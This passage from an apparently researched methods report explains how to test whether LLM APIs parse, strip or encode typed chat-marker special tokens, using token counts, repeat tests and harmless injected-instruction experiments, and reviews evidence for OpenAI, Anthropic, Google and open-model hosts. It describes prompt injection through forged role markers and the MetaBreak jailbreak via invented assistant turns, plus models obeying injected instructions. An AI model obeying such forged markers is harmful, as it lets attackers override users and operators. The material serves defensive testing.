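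With a single copy, the counts for stripping and parsing differ by only one token, and a reported count can easily be off by that much. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that the real number of input tokens might differ from its endpoint's count "by a small amount". If each count can be off by up to two tokens, the difference between two counts can be off by up to four, so one copy of a parsed string could appear to add anywhere from −3 to 5 tokens. With ten copies, the same error changes t by at most 0.4, so the result still rounds to 1.

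Some errors occur only at the edges of a message. *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter*, a technical report on an attempt to recover Claude's vocabulary from its token counts, describes two. A message containing one letter came to 8 tokens, but one containing a single digit came to 9. Because the project had subtracted 7 from every count, it mistook 1,006 digit tokens for pairs of tokens and rejected them. A line break at the end of a message added nothing to the count, and the project concluded that the API deletes line breaks there. *ctok*, Sander Land's program for reproducing Claude's counts offline, instead offsets them against the tokens that surround the message. A string at the end of a message can therefore appear to add no tokens even if the service has not deleted it, which is a good reason to put a separator after the last copy.

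Sending at least three different numbers of copies shows whether the token totals lie on a straight line. In the example, a parsed string gives totals of 30, 40 and 60 for 5, 10 and 20 copies, which do. If the real totals do not lie on a line, something is merging, or the service treats some copies differently from others.

Long test messages cost nothing on Anthropic's token counting endpoint, which is free and allows 5,000 requests a minute even at the lowest usage tier. According to the personal notes at kb.iter.ca (2026), the endpoint accepted requests of up to about 30 million tokens. On an endpoint that generates replies, the tester pays for the input. Ten parsed markers may produce a very odd reply, but its content does not matter here, so the tester can limit it to a few tokens.

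### Separators that merge

Adding more copies of the string does not correct an error that occurs in every copy. The main error of this kind is merging, in which the tokenizer joins the edge of the string to the separator, or one separator to the next, into a single token.

A space is a poor separator for this reason. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) measured two Claude models in September 2026 and found that a space after a word merges into the next word, while a space after a number is a separate token. "3333 pears" therefore has one more token than "3333pears". Spaces also merge with each other, and in the technical report on Claude's vocabulary, any run of up to 16 spaces was a single token. If a tester used single spaces as separators in the example above, the ten-copy control would be 20 tokens instead of 30, because all eleven spaces would merge into one token. A parsed string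 would still be 40 tokens if its spaces stayed separate, so t would be 2 instead of 1.

Letters can also merge into a single token, and the merges change between models. According to kb.iter.ca, 80,000 copies of the letter "x" came to 80,011 tokens on a new Claude tokenizer in April 2026, so each "x" was a separate token. The older tokenizer had merged them in groups of four. Both tokenizers merged the letter "c" in pairs.

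The technical report uses a section sign (§) on each side of the text and subtracts the count for two section signs alone from the total. On 1,000 randomly chosen tokens, this gave the correct count in at least 99.8% of cases. Another tokenizer may treat the sign differently, so the tester should first send 5, 10 and 20 section signs alone and check that the count rises by the same amount per added sign.

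A tester can check whether a string merges with its separator by counting the tokens in the two pieces separately and then joined, subtracting the overhead each time. If the joined text has fewer tokens than the two pieces counted separately, they have merged. Equal totals don't prove that there is a token boundary between the pieces, contrary to the technical report. For example, a tokenizer might split "abc" into "a" and "bc" but treat "ab" as one token when it stands alone. Then "ab" and "c" are two tokens separately and two together, although there is no boundary between them. This doesn't affect the count test, which only requires the totals to add up.

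### Finding the number of ordinary tokens

If the tokenizer is public, the tester can run the whole test message through it twice, once with special-token parsing off and once with it on. This predicts the total for each case, including the effect of any merging with the separators. It also helps distinguish rewriting from encoding as text, since a service that adds a character will often report more tokens than predicted for plain text.

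The prediction depends on correctly guessing which tokenizer the service uses. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI has not confirmed whether GPT-6 uses the same tokenizer as the GPT-5 family. He cites a test by William Liu in which seven models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6, gave identical counts for each of 31 texts, 44,794 tokens in all. These matching counts make a shared tokenizer likely, at least for ordinary text.

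Anthropic and Google have not published the tokenizers for Claude and Gemini, so *The African Language Tax (2026)*, a comparison of how many tokens different languages need, excluded both. Their endpoints return a total but not the vocabulary or the pieces into which the text was split. The tester can still estimate k with the look-alike control, by measuring several look-alikes that have different harmless words between the same brackets and bars. If each look-alike adds between 5 and 7 tokens and the candidate adds 1, the tokenizer very probably has a separate entry for the candidate. If the candidate adds 6, the service is probably encoding it as text, though it might be rewriting it, or the string might not be a special token. If neither the candidate nor any of the look-alikes adds tokens, the service is probably stripping by pattern.

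The tester can also use the candidate as its own control by cutting it in two, placing each half between separators, and counting the tokens in each. Neither half is a special token, so if each half takes three tokens and the whole takes one, the tokenizer has recognized the complete string. A small difference is weak evidence, because ordinary text can also take fewer tokens when it is whole. The Claude tokenizer in the technical report used two tokens for "hel" and only one for "hell".

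Token counts can reveal special handling that a provider has not documented. Land fitted *ctok* to Claude's recorded counts for more than two million texts, and it then matched the count exactly for all 250 documents in a separate test set. *ctok* needs two rules for reserved strings to match Claude's counts. The first removes a certain prefix when it comes right after the opening bracket of a tag, which looks like stripping. The second applies to the two speaker names in Claude's old prompt format when they follow a blank line and end in a colon. *ctok* gives each name a dedicated token on models up to Opus 4.7, which looks like parsing, and treats it as ordinary text from Opus 4.8 onward. Repeating a count test on each new model could catch such changes.

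### Reading the right number

The three largest providers report the input count under different names.

| Provider | Field from the counting endpoint | Input field with a real reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `input_tokens` | `input_tokens` or `prompt_tokens`, depending on the API |
| Anthropic | `input_tokens` | `input_tokens`, plus two fields for cached input |
| Google | `totalTokens` | `prompt_token_count` or `total_input_tokens`, depending on the API |

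Google lists the first of its two reply fields in the guide to its standard method for generating content, and the second in *Understand and count tokens*, which covers a newer interface.

A tester should use these input fields and ignore the overall total, which also includes the output. In *Discrepancy in Token Counts*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes asking o4-mini to say hello world. The visible answer was 4 tokens, but the API reported 214 output tokens, 192 of them for hidden reasoning. The remaining 18 are probably formatting. OpenAI explains that its models generate tokens to mark channels, tool calls and other structure, and that these count as output even when the reasoning count is zero. The number of these tokens varies between replies, so a tester can't attribute a difference of ten tokens in the overall total to the input.

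Caching can also distort the input count. A provider that stores the beginning of a prompt for reuse may report those tokens separately. Documentation for a Glitch9 software library reproduces Anthropic's explanation that the total input is the sum of `input_tokens` and the two cache fields. A tester who repeats a long message and reads only `input_tokens` might see the number drop and mistake this for the API stripping special tokens. Google's counting endpoint includes cached content in its total.

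The overhead includes hidden instructions and message markers. A forum user measured it on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini by deleting and duplicating messages, and found 4 extra tokens per message and 3 per request. This agrees with an older complaint, *Using the API the token count is off*, in which the message "hi" came to 8 tokens on GPT-3.5 Turbo, one for the word and seven for overhead.

Subtracting the control's count removes any constant overhead, but the overhead differs between models. *ctok* assumes 7 tokens of overhead for a single message on Claude models up to Opus 4.6 and 6 on Opus 4.8. Its counts for Opus 4.7 imply 11, which equals the surplus in kb.iter.ca's test with 80,000 letters. The overhead could also change during a test if a service adds the date or looks up documents that match the message. Sending the candidate and its control close together, and repeating the pair later,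 reduces that risk.

### When the counter and the model disagree

A count shows how some tokenizer handled the text. It is still possible that the model received something else.

According to Google's *Method* page, its counting endpoint runs the model's tokenizer on the input and returns the token count. It doesn't generate an answer, so the count comes from a separate call from the one that does. OpenAI makes the strongest promise, that its endpoint returns "the exact count the model will receive". In its May 2026 guide, Anthropic promised not to bill for tokens it adds itself, so the billed count can differ by design from the number of tokens the model receives.

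*Token Inflation (2026)* examines whether customers can catch a provider that deliberately overstates its token counts. It shows how a dishonest provider could defeat three published auditing methods. It concludes that outsiders can verify a count only if something, such as trusted hardware, ties it to the actual computation.

A provider can create the same gap by accident if it counts tokens for billing with one program, prepares the model's input with another, and the two have different settings for special tokens. For example, suppose a host counted tokens with the default settings of Qwen's tokenizer but assembled chats with Qwen's own chat function. It would report one token for a marker that the model received as several.

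The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the counting program encodes the string as text but the model's server parses it as a special token, the count will be k and the service will appear to filter a string it does not. The usage figure from a real reply may not reveal the mistake, because it may come from the same counting code. An exact copy in the repeat test is better supporting evidence, because it depends on what reached the model.

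Google Cloud's *List and count tokens* describes an endpoint that returns the tokens in a text prompt and their IDs. On models that support it, a tester can see whether a string becomes one ID or several without estimating k. However, the list comes from a separate call, so the model's actual input could still differ.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro experiment

*Experimenting with Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and system tokens*, an anonymous post from May 13, 2025, describes a case in which the token count didn't seem to match the model's behavior. Other people had claimed that Gemini used certain strings, each made of "ctrl" and a number in angle brackets, as tokens to mark its hidden reasoning and the end of a message. When the author put these strings into prompts, Google's API counted each one as a single input token.

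By the simple rule, t = 1 means the service parsed the string as a special token. But in testing, Gemini treated the strings as ordinary text. It could repeat them whole or in parts and reason about them. The separate count of reasoning tokens also suggested that the strings did not control its reasoning.

This is weak evidence. Nobody knows who ran the experiment, and the post gives no prompts, raw counts or number of trials. It also reports no look-alike control, such as the same string with a number that Gemini does not use, so a reader cannot tell whether only the suspected markers count as a single token. Several newer models have since replaced the one tested.

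If the observations are right, they have at least three possible explanations, and the post doesn't establish which is correct. The author's theory is that Gemini marks its reasoning with other tokens, which a later program replaces with the numbered strings, so the model never learns to use those strings. Alternatively, the counting call may have parsed the strings as single tokens while the model's server encoded them as text, which would explain why Gemini could break them into parts so easily. Or the strings may have reached the model as single tokens whose spelling it had learned, just as a model can usually spell a common word that it receives as one token.

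Even an accurate token count does not identify the tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* concludes that Claude groups digits in threes from the start of a number, while *ctok* groups them from the end. Both fit the counts, because a five-digit number takes two tokens either way. Similarly, a count of one could stand for a working chat marker, an unused vocabulary entry or an ordinary word. If the candidate takes one token and its look-alikes take several, the tester can be fairly confident that the candidate has its own entry, but only the model's behavior can show whether that entry works as a control token.

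## Looking for a change in the model's behaviour

The tester puts a harmless instruction after the candidate string and checks whether the model follows it as if it were in a new message from another role.

### Designing the prompt

The instruction has to be one that the model would normally ignore. A model will usually follow "end your reply with the word lantern" in a user's message, with or without a special token in front, so the tester can instead hide the instruction in text the model is asked to process. For example, the user asks for a one-sentence summary of a note about a bakery's opening hours, with the special token and the instruction in the middle of the note. The model will summarize the note if it treats all of it as text to process, but may end its reply with "lantern" if it treats the token as a message boundary. Only a reply that ends with the word counts as a reaction,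 because a good summary might mention the instruction.

Giving the model a competing instruction also helps. If the system message asks for every reply to end with "harbor" and the test input asks for a different word, the last word shows which instruction the model followed. A reply with neither word shows that something else went wrong.

The tester then sends each note in four versions that differ only in what comes directly before the instruction:

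| Version | Text before the instruction |
|---|---|
| Special-token string | The candidate marker and a role name |
| Look-alike control | The same, with an invented word inside the marker |
| Plain role label | "System:" |
| No marker | A line break |

Zhan and colleagues used the first three of these in their experiments on open models. They also tried the real marker with its first letter capitalized, which keeps its length and shape but stops the tokenizer from recognizing it.

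### An example with invented counts

Suppose a tester writes 40 different notes and sends each one in all four versions. These numbers are invented:

| Version | Replies ending in "lantern", out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Special-token string | 26 |
| Look-alike control | 9 |
| Plain role label | 11 |
| No marker | 4 |

Suppose that, of the candidate and the look-alike, only the candidate worked in 19 notes and only the look-alike in 2. The exact McNemar test, which Zhan and colleagues also use, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two versions were equally effective. With b notes going one way and c the other, it is

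p = 2 × Pr[X ≤ min(b, c)],

where X is the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. Here p = 2 × (1 + 21 + 210) / 2²¹, or about 0.0002, so chance is a poor explanation.

The plain label also had some effect. If it worked in 8 notes where the version without a marker failed, and the reverse happened in 1, p is about 0.04. This imaginary model therefore seems to respond a little to anything that looks like a change of speaker, and much more to the real marker.

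Individual replies are less stable than these totals. When Zhan and colleagues repeated identical runs at temperature 0, between 0.8% and 23.7% of individual outcomes changed. At the highest rate, about nine of the 40 notes would give a different result on a second run.

The 26 and the 9 do not establish that the service parsed the marker, because the model may have recognised it from its spelling alone.

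### Why a reaction does not prove parsing

Zhan and colleagues measured how much the spelling of a marker matters when the model receives no reserved IDs. The table shows differences, in percentage points, in how often models followed an injected instruction. The middle column compares the real marker with a copy whose first letter is capitalised, both of which reached the model as ordinary text. The last column compares a parsed marker with a look-alike.

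| Model | Marker as text, compared with capitalized marker | Parsed marker, compared with look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +39.1 | +43.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 | +31.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | +4.1 | +45.1 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | +0.3 | +55.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.4 | +51.5 |

On Qwen3-8B, the two columns are nearly the same, so a tester who found a 40-point difference on an API running that model could not tell whether the service parsed the marker or encoded it as text. On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, a difference of that size would point strongly to parsing, because the spelling alone did almost nothing. A tester does not know whether a proprietary model responds to the spelling alone, so the look-alike is a weaker control here than in the count test, where the model's familiarity with a marker makes no difference.

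Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell offer an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They built probes, linear classifiers that estimate which role a model assigns to each token it reads. They placed identical copies of passages from web text and other training data between the tags of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They ran the copies through the model and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. The probes learned to predict the role from these numbers. Since every passage appeared under every role, the probes could not rely on the content and had to learn how the tags change the hidden states. For a new token with hidden state h, the probe gives a probability for each role, such as P(reasoning | h).

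Ye and colleagues tried the probes on a conversation about growing tomatoes that included reasoning written by the model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the reasoning text scored 85% for the reasoning role on average. With no tags, it scored 83%. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, it scored 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role. The model apparently recognized its reasoning by how it was written, and the tags made hardly any difference.

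One conversation about tomatoes is weak evidence, but a larger test on four open models gave similar results. Ye and colleagues put text written by real users between tool tags, and it still scored 76% to 88% for the user role and at most 20% for the tool role.

Even a plain statement such as "The following text is from the user" can change the user score. Ye and colleagues placed one fixed command in 212 different frames inside a web page. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. The highest-scoring frame used ChatML markers, although gpt-oss-20b uses a different format, Harmony. A marker from another company's template can therefore change which role a model assigns to text, even when the marker is not a special token for that model.

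The probes need access to hidden states, so only the provider can use them on a proprietary API. Ye and colleagues tested models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate roles better. The scores also predict what happens in an attack only moderately well. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) trained similar probes on newer Qwen and Gemma models and, in an exploratory analysis, got detection scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

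Style doesn't always affect a model's behaviour more than tags do. Three of the four model families in Zhan and colleagues' main experiment relied heavily on the reserved IDs. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that changing only the role tag around an identical passage affects whether models point out an error. Both findings suggest that a behaviour test can detect real tags on some models, but they don't show whether a particular reaction came from a real tag.

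### Why no reaction does not prove filtering

A service may also parse a marker without any clear change in the model's behaviour. In one of Zhan and colleagues' two attack types, Qwen3-8B followed the injected instruction in 90.9% of cases when the software parsed the markers and in 89.5% when it encoded them as text. The difference was not significant in any of five runs, so a tester watching only the model's behaviour would have seen no sign of parsing.

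The role being forged may have little influence on the model even when it is genuine. Ye and colleagues cite earlier studies in which moving an instruction between genuine system and user messages often left the output unchanged. Position in the prompt may explain this. When they probed gpt-oss-20b, the start of a prompt scored high for the system role whatever its tags, while a correctly tagged system message that began at token 100 scored only 5%. A forged system message usually starts later than that. If it has no effect, the tester can try forging a user message inside a tool result, because the user role has more authority than the tool role.

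Finally, developers train models to resist injected instructions, so a model might receive a genuine message boundary, recognize it as a trick and continue its summary.

The pattern across all four versions is more useful than any single rate:

| Pattern | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Only the candidate works | Parsing; a model that knows the marker's spelling |
| Candidate, look-alike and plain label all work | A model that reacts to anything resembling a role boundary; the service may or may not filter |
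| All four work | The instruction is too easy to follow, so the test is uninformative |
| None works | Filtering; a model that resists; a forged role with little weight |
| The look-alike works better than the candidate | Stripping, which leaves the role name without its marker; encoding as text, if the model distrusts the real marker |

### What Promptfoo's automated test measures

Promptfoo, a widely used open-source tool for testing applications built on language models, has a test for this purpose. According to Promptfoo's *Special Token Injection for LLMs*, the test generates messages that use conversation markers to close the user's turn and open a forged system or assistant turn. The forged turn contains an instruction to answer with a specific phrase. The tool then checks whether the reply contains that phrase, which would mean that the model followed the injected instruction.

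That result measures whether the markers can manipulate the model, not whether the service filters them. The application fails if the model obeys the markers, even when the service has encoded them all as text. It can also pass when the service parses every marker as a special token, as long as the model resists.

The documentation doesn't describe any comparison with look-alike markers, plain labels or no markers at all. In its one example, the user asks about the weather and, in the same message, demands a fixed phrase. Many models would probably comply even without markers, because the request comes from the user.

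Another problem is that some of the listed formats are ordinary text for most models. Besides ChatML's markers, the list includes the labels "Human:" and "Assistant:" and generic tags with a role name in angle brackets. Even a perfect filter for special tokens would usually leave these unchanged, so a tester who wants to learn about filtering needs to check which format caused a failure. (Claude is a partial exception, since *ctok* needs dedicated tokens for "Human:" and "Assistant:" to match the counts of some older Claude models.)

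Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins*, the list of the tool's tests, explains that a trained model writes the test messages and that the free edition relies on Promptfoo's servers for this test. Two runs may therefore use different wording. To check whether special tokens caused a failure, a tester can save the messages that produced it and resend them with the markers replaced by look-alikes, then replaced by plain labels, then removed. If the failures continue without any markers, special tokens were not the cause.

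The original verdict is still useful to a company that wants to know whether its chatbot is easy to hijack. Buyers comparing providers may want to know that OpenAI, one of the tested providers, announced in March 2026 that it was acquiring Promptfoo, which owns the test (OpenAI, 2026).

### Checking one's own template first

Developers who test through their own application should first check whether it changes the markers before they reach the API. Many applications build prompts from a template with slots for the user's data. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) examines Handlebars, a template language that Microsoft's Semantic Kernel uses for prompts by default. A slot in double braces escapes the inserted text for HTML, so `<` becomes `&lt;`, while a slot in triple braces inserts the text unchanged.

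Rashidi passed the role markers of six formats through the escaping function and checked which came out byte-for-byte identical. This test is deterministic and needs no model, so one run is enough.

| Format | Kinds of marker tested | Kinds that survived |
|---|---|---|
| ChatML | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 0 |
| XML-style tags | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 6 | 2 |
| "Human:" and "Assistant:" | 2 | 2 |
| Markdown headings | 2 | 2 |

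The function rewrites angle brackets, ampersands, quotation marks and equals signs, because those characters matter in HTML. It leaves square brackets, colons and hash signs alone, so it altered Llama 2's markers in angle brackets but not those in square brackets.

A developer can repeat this check in a few lines of code by inserting each of the model's markers through the real template and comparing the result with the original. Rashidi's table applies only to Handlebars, because other template languages escape different characters. If the template changes a marker, the provider never receives the original, so a behaviour test through the application can't show whether the provider filters it. The provider may still filter a marker that the template leaves unchanged.

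Escaping also has a drawback for ordinary users, since the model receives "R&D" as `R&amp;D`. A template treats all inserted text alike, so the developer can use a harmless example like this one to confirm that escaping is switched on.

### When the three tests disagree

Token counts and copies give evidence about what reached the model, whereas behaviour also depends on how the model processed it. When the tests conflict, the tester should therefore rely mainly on counts and copies to decide whether the API filters special tokens, and treat behaviour as supporting evidence.

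| Tokens added | Repeat test | Behaviour test | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several, as predicted for text | Exact copy | Candidate has an effect | Encoding as text, with a model that reacts to the marker's spelling |
| Several, as predicted for text | Fails for the candidate but not the look-alike | Candidate has an effect | Possible parsing, hidden by a separate counting program |
| None | String missing | Instruction has an effect | Stripping, with a model that follows what is left |
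| One | String missing or reply breaks off | No effect | Parsing, with a model that resists |
| One | Exact copy | No effect | Unresolved |

The first row is probably the most common conflict. Suppose that in the invented example the marker adds six tokens, as its look-alikes do, and the model copies it exactly. The service then very likely filters the marker by encoding it as text, but the 26 reactions show that the filter does not fully protect this model. Both findings belong in the test report, stated separately.

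The second row could mean that the counting program and the model's server use different settings. A failed copy alone does not prove this, so the tester should also ask the model to spell the candidate and the look-alike with hyphens between the characters. If it can spell only the look-alike, parsing is the better explanation.

For the third row, the tester can compare the candidate with the plain label and the version without a marker. Stripping leaves only the role name and the instruction, so the candidate should work about as well as a bare role name.

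Knowing what software the host uses can also help a tester interpret the results. Yang and colleagues examined the tokenizers of 256 popular open-weight chat models, and every one converted a marker typed into a message to its reserved ID. In 99.6% of them, the standard function for applying the chat template did the same. A company that hosts one of these models with default settings therefore probably parses markers, so a tester needs more evidence to conclude that it filters them.

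Suppose a tester is initially 90% sure that such a host parses markers and 10% sure that it encodes them as text. In Yang and colleagues' repeat test, models copied the markers exactly in 6.8% of cases when the markers were parsed and in 74% when they were encoded as text. One exact copy would therefore raise the probability of encoding as text from 10% to about 55%, or 0.1 × 74 / (0.1 × 74 + 0.9 × 6.8). If the marker also counted as several tokens, encoding as text would be clearly the more likely explanation.

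The last row matches the Gemini 2.5 Pro experiment, where each string counted as one token but the model could repeat it and take it apart. More behaviour tests will not resolve this, because a parsed token with no effect and a string encoded as text can produce the same behaviour. An endpoint that lists token IDs might help, if it uses the same code as the model's server. Otherwise the tester should publish all three results and report the case as unresolved, rather than accept the conclusion that two of them support.

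## What is known about each provider

Public evidence does not establish what the current APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do when a user types a special token. There is very little evidence about Anthropic and Google. There is more about OpenAI, but most of it is old or ambiguous. More is known about companies that host open-weight models, because anyone can inspect the tokenizers they start from.

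### OpenAI

OpenAI published its description of ChatML in early March 2023, when it opened the ChatGPT API to developers, and Rickard's *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* reproduced the format the same day. ChatML was a list in which each special token was a separate object labeled "token" and everything else was an ordinary string. A user's text could therefore become a special token only if a later program converted it. OpenAI's description also included a second form, which wrote the conversation as one raw string, and its warning about injection applied to that form. *prompt injection attack on gpt 4*, an article from the security company Robust Intelligence, quotes the warning and mentions an attempt to fix the problem by sanitizing user input.

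The warning shows that OpenAI knew about the problem from the start. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI's servers did, because it concerned ways to write down a conversation, and Rickard noted that the API did not yet include ChatML. One can infer that the servers used only the safe form, but that inference is dated because OpenAI stopped documenting the format in August 2023.

OpenAI published Harmony, the message format for gpt-oss, on August 5, 2025. It comes with a list of markers and reserved IDs, and a library that converts messages to tokens. OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss through an API that they need not worry about the format, because the host's software will handle it. The host therefore determines what happens to a marker that a user types.

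OpenAI's closed models probably use some of the same markers as Harmony. Asimov's Addendum calls the formats very similar, citing OpenAI's remark that it designed Harmony to mimic the Responses API, but that remark may refer only to how requests are organized. OpenAI's archived guide *How to format inputs to ChatGPT models* (2023) is better evidence. Comments in its token-counting code for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 name the markers "start", "message" and "end", which Harmony also uses. Asimov's Addendum also found that changing the reasoning setting on o1 and o4-mini prevents the cached beginning of a prompt from being reused. That would happen if these models, like gpt-oss, receive the setting before the conversation. Harmony's markers are therefore good candidates for testing OpenAI's API, though knowing their names doesn't show how the API handles them.

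The vanishing strings of 2023 and Karpathy's failed repetition in 2024 were observed in the ChatGPT app, but two threads on OpenAI's developer forum concern the API. In *Failed to generate output due to special tokens in the input*, a developer reports that requests that had worked a few days earlier suddenly began to fail with the error message in the title. The message did not identify the characters responsible. This looks like a clear case of the API rejecting input that contains special tokens.

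*Model fails to generate after generating special tokens* describes the same error on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The developer had sent source code that happened to contain ChatML markers and asked for a full corrected copy. The API returned a valid answer when the reply was limited to 357 tokens or fewer, and the error when the limit was higher. This makes it less likely that the API rejects input containing special tokens, because a filter that checks only the input would have refused the request at any limit.

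The developer suspected that tokens in the model's reply had caused the error, and noticed that the last ones before the cutoff also appeared in the prompt. The model had probably reached a marker while copying the code, which would mean the API had not stripped the markers. The valid answer also fits encoding as text better than parsing, because parsed markers would have split the user's message in the middle of the code. This is a single undated report without a look-alike control, from no earlier than July 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o mini. A tester who gets this error can resend the request with a very low reply limit. If the request then succeeds, the API is not rejecting the string on input.

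There is newer evidence that the ChatGPT app filters some text, but it concerns invisible characters rather than special tokens. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the free web versions of three chatbots by asking each to repeat a text containing 130 such characters. DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat returned all 130, while ChatGPT returned 32. The paper attributes the loss to filtering, although a model that skips characters when copying would produce the same result.

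OpenAI's API probably filters chat markers in some way, and the GPT-4o thread is weak evidence that it encodes them as ordinary text. I would not make a stronger claim about any current model.

### Anthropic

Anthropic does not disclose its chat template, according to Asimov's Addendum, and its guide to token counting does not list the markers either.

The most detailed outside measurement comes from Land's program *ctok*, in which the dedicated tokens for Claude's two old speaker names disappear from Opus 4.8 onward. Anthropic may have started filtering the names then, or it may have dropped two tokens it no longer used. The token counts fit both explanations, and neither explanation shows how the API treats the markers in Claude's current template.

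According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 discusses a different defense, linear probes that flag injected instructions. Such probes read the model's hidden states, which are computed only after tokenization, so Anthropic could use them with or without a filter for special tokens. It is still unclear whether Anthropic's API filters chat markers.

### Google

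The main outside evidence on Gemini is the anonymous Gemini 2.5 Pro experiment of May 2025, which was inconclusive.

Google's open-weight models provide a little indirect evidence about the Gemini API. Yang and colleagues examined five Google tokenizers, and all five converted typed markers to reserved IDs by default. A single setting, which splits special tokens into ordinary ones, prevented this in all five. The audit does not show how Google configured the Gemini API or whether Gemini has the same markers. The three OpenAI tokenizers gave the same result, and the same caution applies to them.

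Google Cloud has an endpoint that lists token IDs for some models. On those models, one could compare the token IDs of a suspected marker with those of several look-alikes, a control that the 2025 experiment lacked.

### Companies that host open-weight models

All 256 tokenizers in the audit by Yang and colleagues parsed typed markers as special tokens by default, so a host that keeps the default settings probably does too. The sample was the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, excluding 120 without a chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running the model's own code.

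The setting that splits special tokens is the usual remedy, but 56.6% of the tokenizers still parsed at least one marker with it switched on. The result depends heavily on who published the model:

| Publisher | Tokenizers tested | Still parse a marker with the setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
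| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0% |
| Others | 132 | 50.8% |

The setting covers only tokens that the publisher has labeled as special, and many publishers do not label the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning that way.

These results are about tokenizers, and a commercial host can add its own filter. But evidence from running software also suggests that special tokens in the input get parsed. Zhan and colleagues report that vLLM parses markers inside tool results. The odd replies from Poe and HuggingChat, and the crashes that placeholder tokens have caused on cloud services, are easiest to explain if the hosts did not filter. A customer can start by assuming that a host of this kind parses special tokens, but still needs to test the particular service.

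### A misreading of the MetaBreak results

Zhu and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 through their APIs without typing any special tokens. Their experiment therefore does not show that either API parses special tokens in user input, although readers could easily conclude this from the paper's title, which refers to jailbreaks by "special token manipulation".

Zhu and colleagues forged an assistant reply on the open models by typing markers into a user's message. On the two proprietary APIs, they instead sent the forged reply as a separate message labeled "assistant" in the JSON, and the provider's software added the real special tokens.

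Supplying invented assistant messages is an ordinary use of the interface, and OpenAI's archived guide recommended it as a way to give the model examples to imitate. Such messages can also weaken a model's refusals. With forged replies, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled rose from 23.4% to 55.5% on GPT-4.1 and from 23.6% to 59.1% on Claude Opus 4. Even perfect filtering of typed markers would not have prevented this, because the forged replies don't depend on them.

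The experiment does not show that the two APIs filter markers, either. A direct test was possible for OpenAI, which had already published several likely marker names, but Zhu and colleagues considered typed markers infeasible against proprietary models because the companies keep their templates secret.

Promptfoo's *Special Token Jailbreak*, a vulnerability database entry, makes the misreading more likely. It describes an attacker who injects special tokens, or ordinary tokens with similar effects, into a user's prompt, using Llama 3 markers as an example. It then lists the GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 APIs among the systems on which researchers had demonstrated the attack, without explaining that the method on those two APIs was different.

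The entry also warns that stripping special tokens is ineffective because an attacker can substitute ordinary tokens. Zhu and colleagues found those substitutes by comparing the vectors that open models assign to their tokens. They ruled out the technique for proprietary models because they could not see those models' vectors. Promptfoo links to the paper and notes that it has not documented any independent reproduction, but the entry alone would mislead readers about both APIs.

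### Did Edelman and colleagues check?

Edelman and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that special tokens in modern chat templates "can never appear inside message content". They say the tokenizer encodes any typed marker as text. If this were established for all modern models, it would answer the question for every provider.

The claim is wrong as a general statement about open models, given the defaults that Yang and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues found. For closed models, it appears to be an assumption. The paper supports it with OpenAI's 2023 ChatML page, which describes how OpenAI could keep markers separate but does not cover Anthropic or Google. The paper repeats in an appendix that tool results reach the models with special tokens split, but it describes no repeat test or count test that would confirm this for a closed API.

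The attack results cannot confirm it either. In one set of tasks, GPT-5.4 carried out the attacker's request in 47.8% of cases when the request came in a tool result with forged markers, and in 49.8% when it came directly from the user. Edelman and colleagues interpret this as the model treating imitation markers as real ones. A service that parsed the markers as special tokens could produce the same numbers, because the model would have received a real message boundary. Claude probably received the forged markers as ordinary text, whatever Anthropic's software does, unless the researchers guessed its secret template.

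The assumption that these companies filter special tokens is still plausible, because they control their own serving software and have had years to fix a well-known problem. But the paper should not count as independent evidence that they did. A simple first check would have been to send ten copies of each marker, and ten look-alikes, to the three companies' token-counting endpoints and compare the counts.

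### The evidence side by side

| Service | Published by the provider | Measured by outsiders | Best inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | ChatML warning (March 2023); Harmony markers (August 2025) | GPT-4o error that depends on reply length (July 2024 or later) | Probably filters chat markers, perhaps by encoding as text; low to moderate confidence |
| ChatGPT app | Nothing specific in the sources above | Vanishing strings (2023); Karpathy's failed repetition (August 2024); lost invisible characters (2025) | Probably stripped markers in 2023; current treatment unknown |
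| Anthropic's API | Token-counting guide, but no chat template | Dedicated tokens for two old speaker names up to Opus 4.7 (2026) | Unknown for current chat markers |
| Google's Gemini API | Token-counting guides and an endpoint that lists IDs | Gemini 2.5 Pro experiment (May 2025) | Unresolved |
| Hosts of open-weight models | Depends on the host | All 256 tokenizers parse by default (September 2026); Poe and HuggingChat replies (2025) | Probably parse under default settings; moderate confidence for any one host |

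### Why results expire

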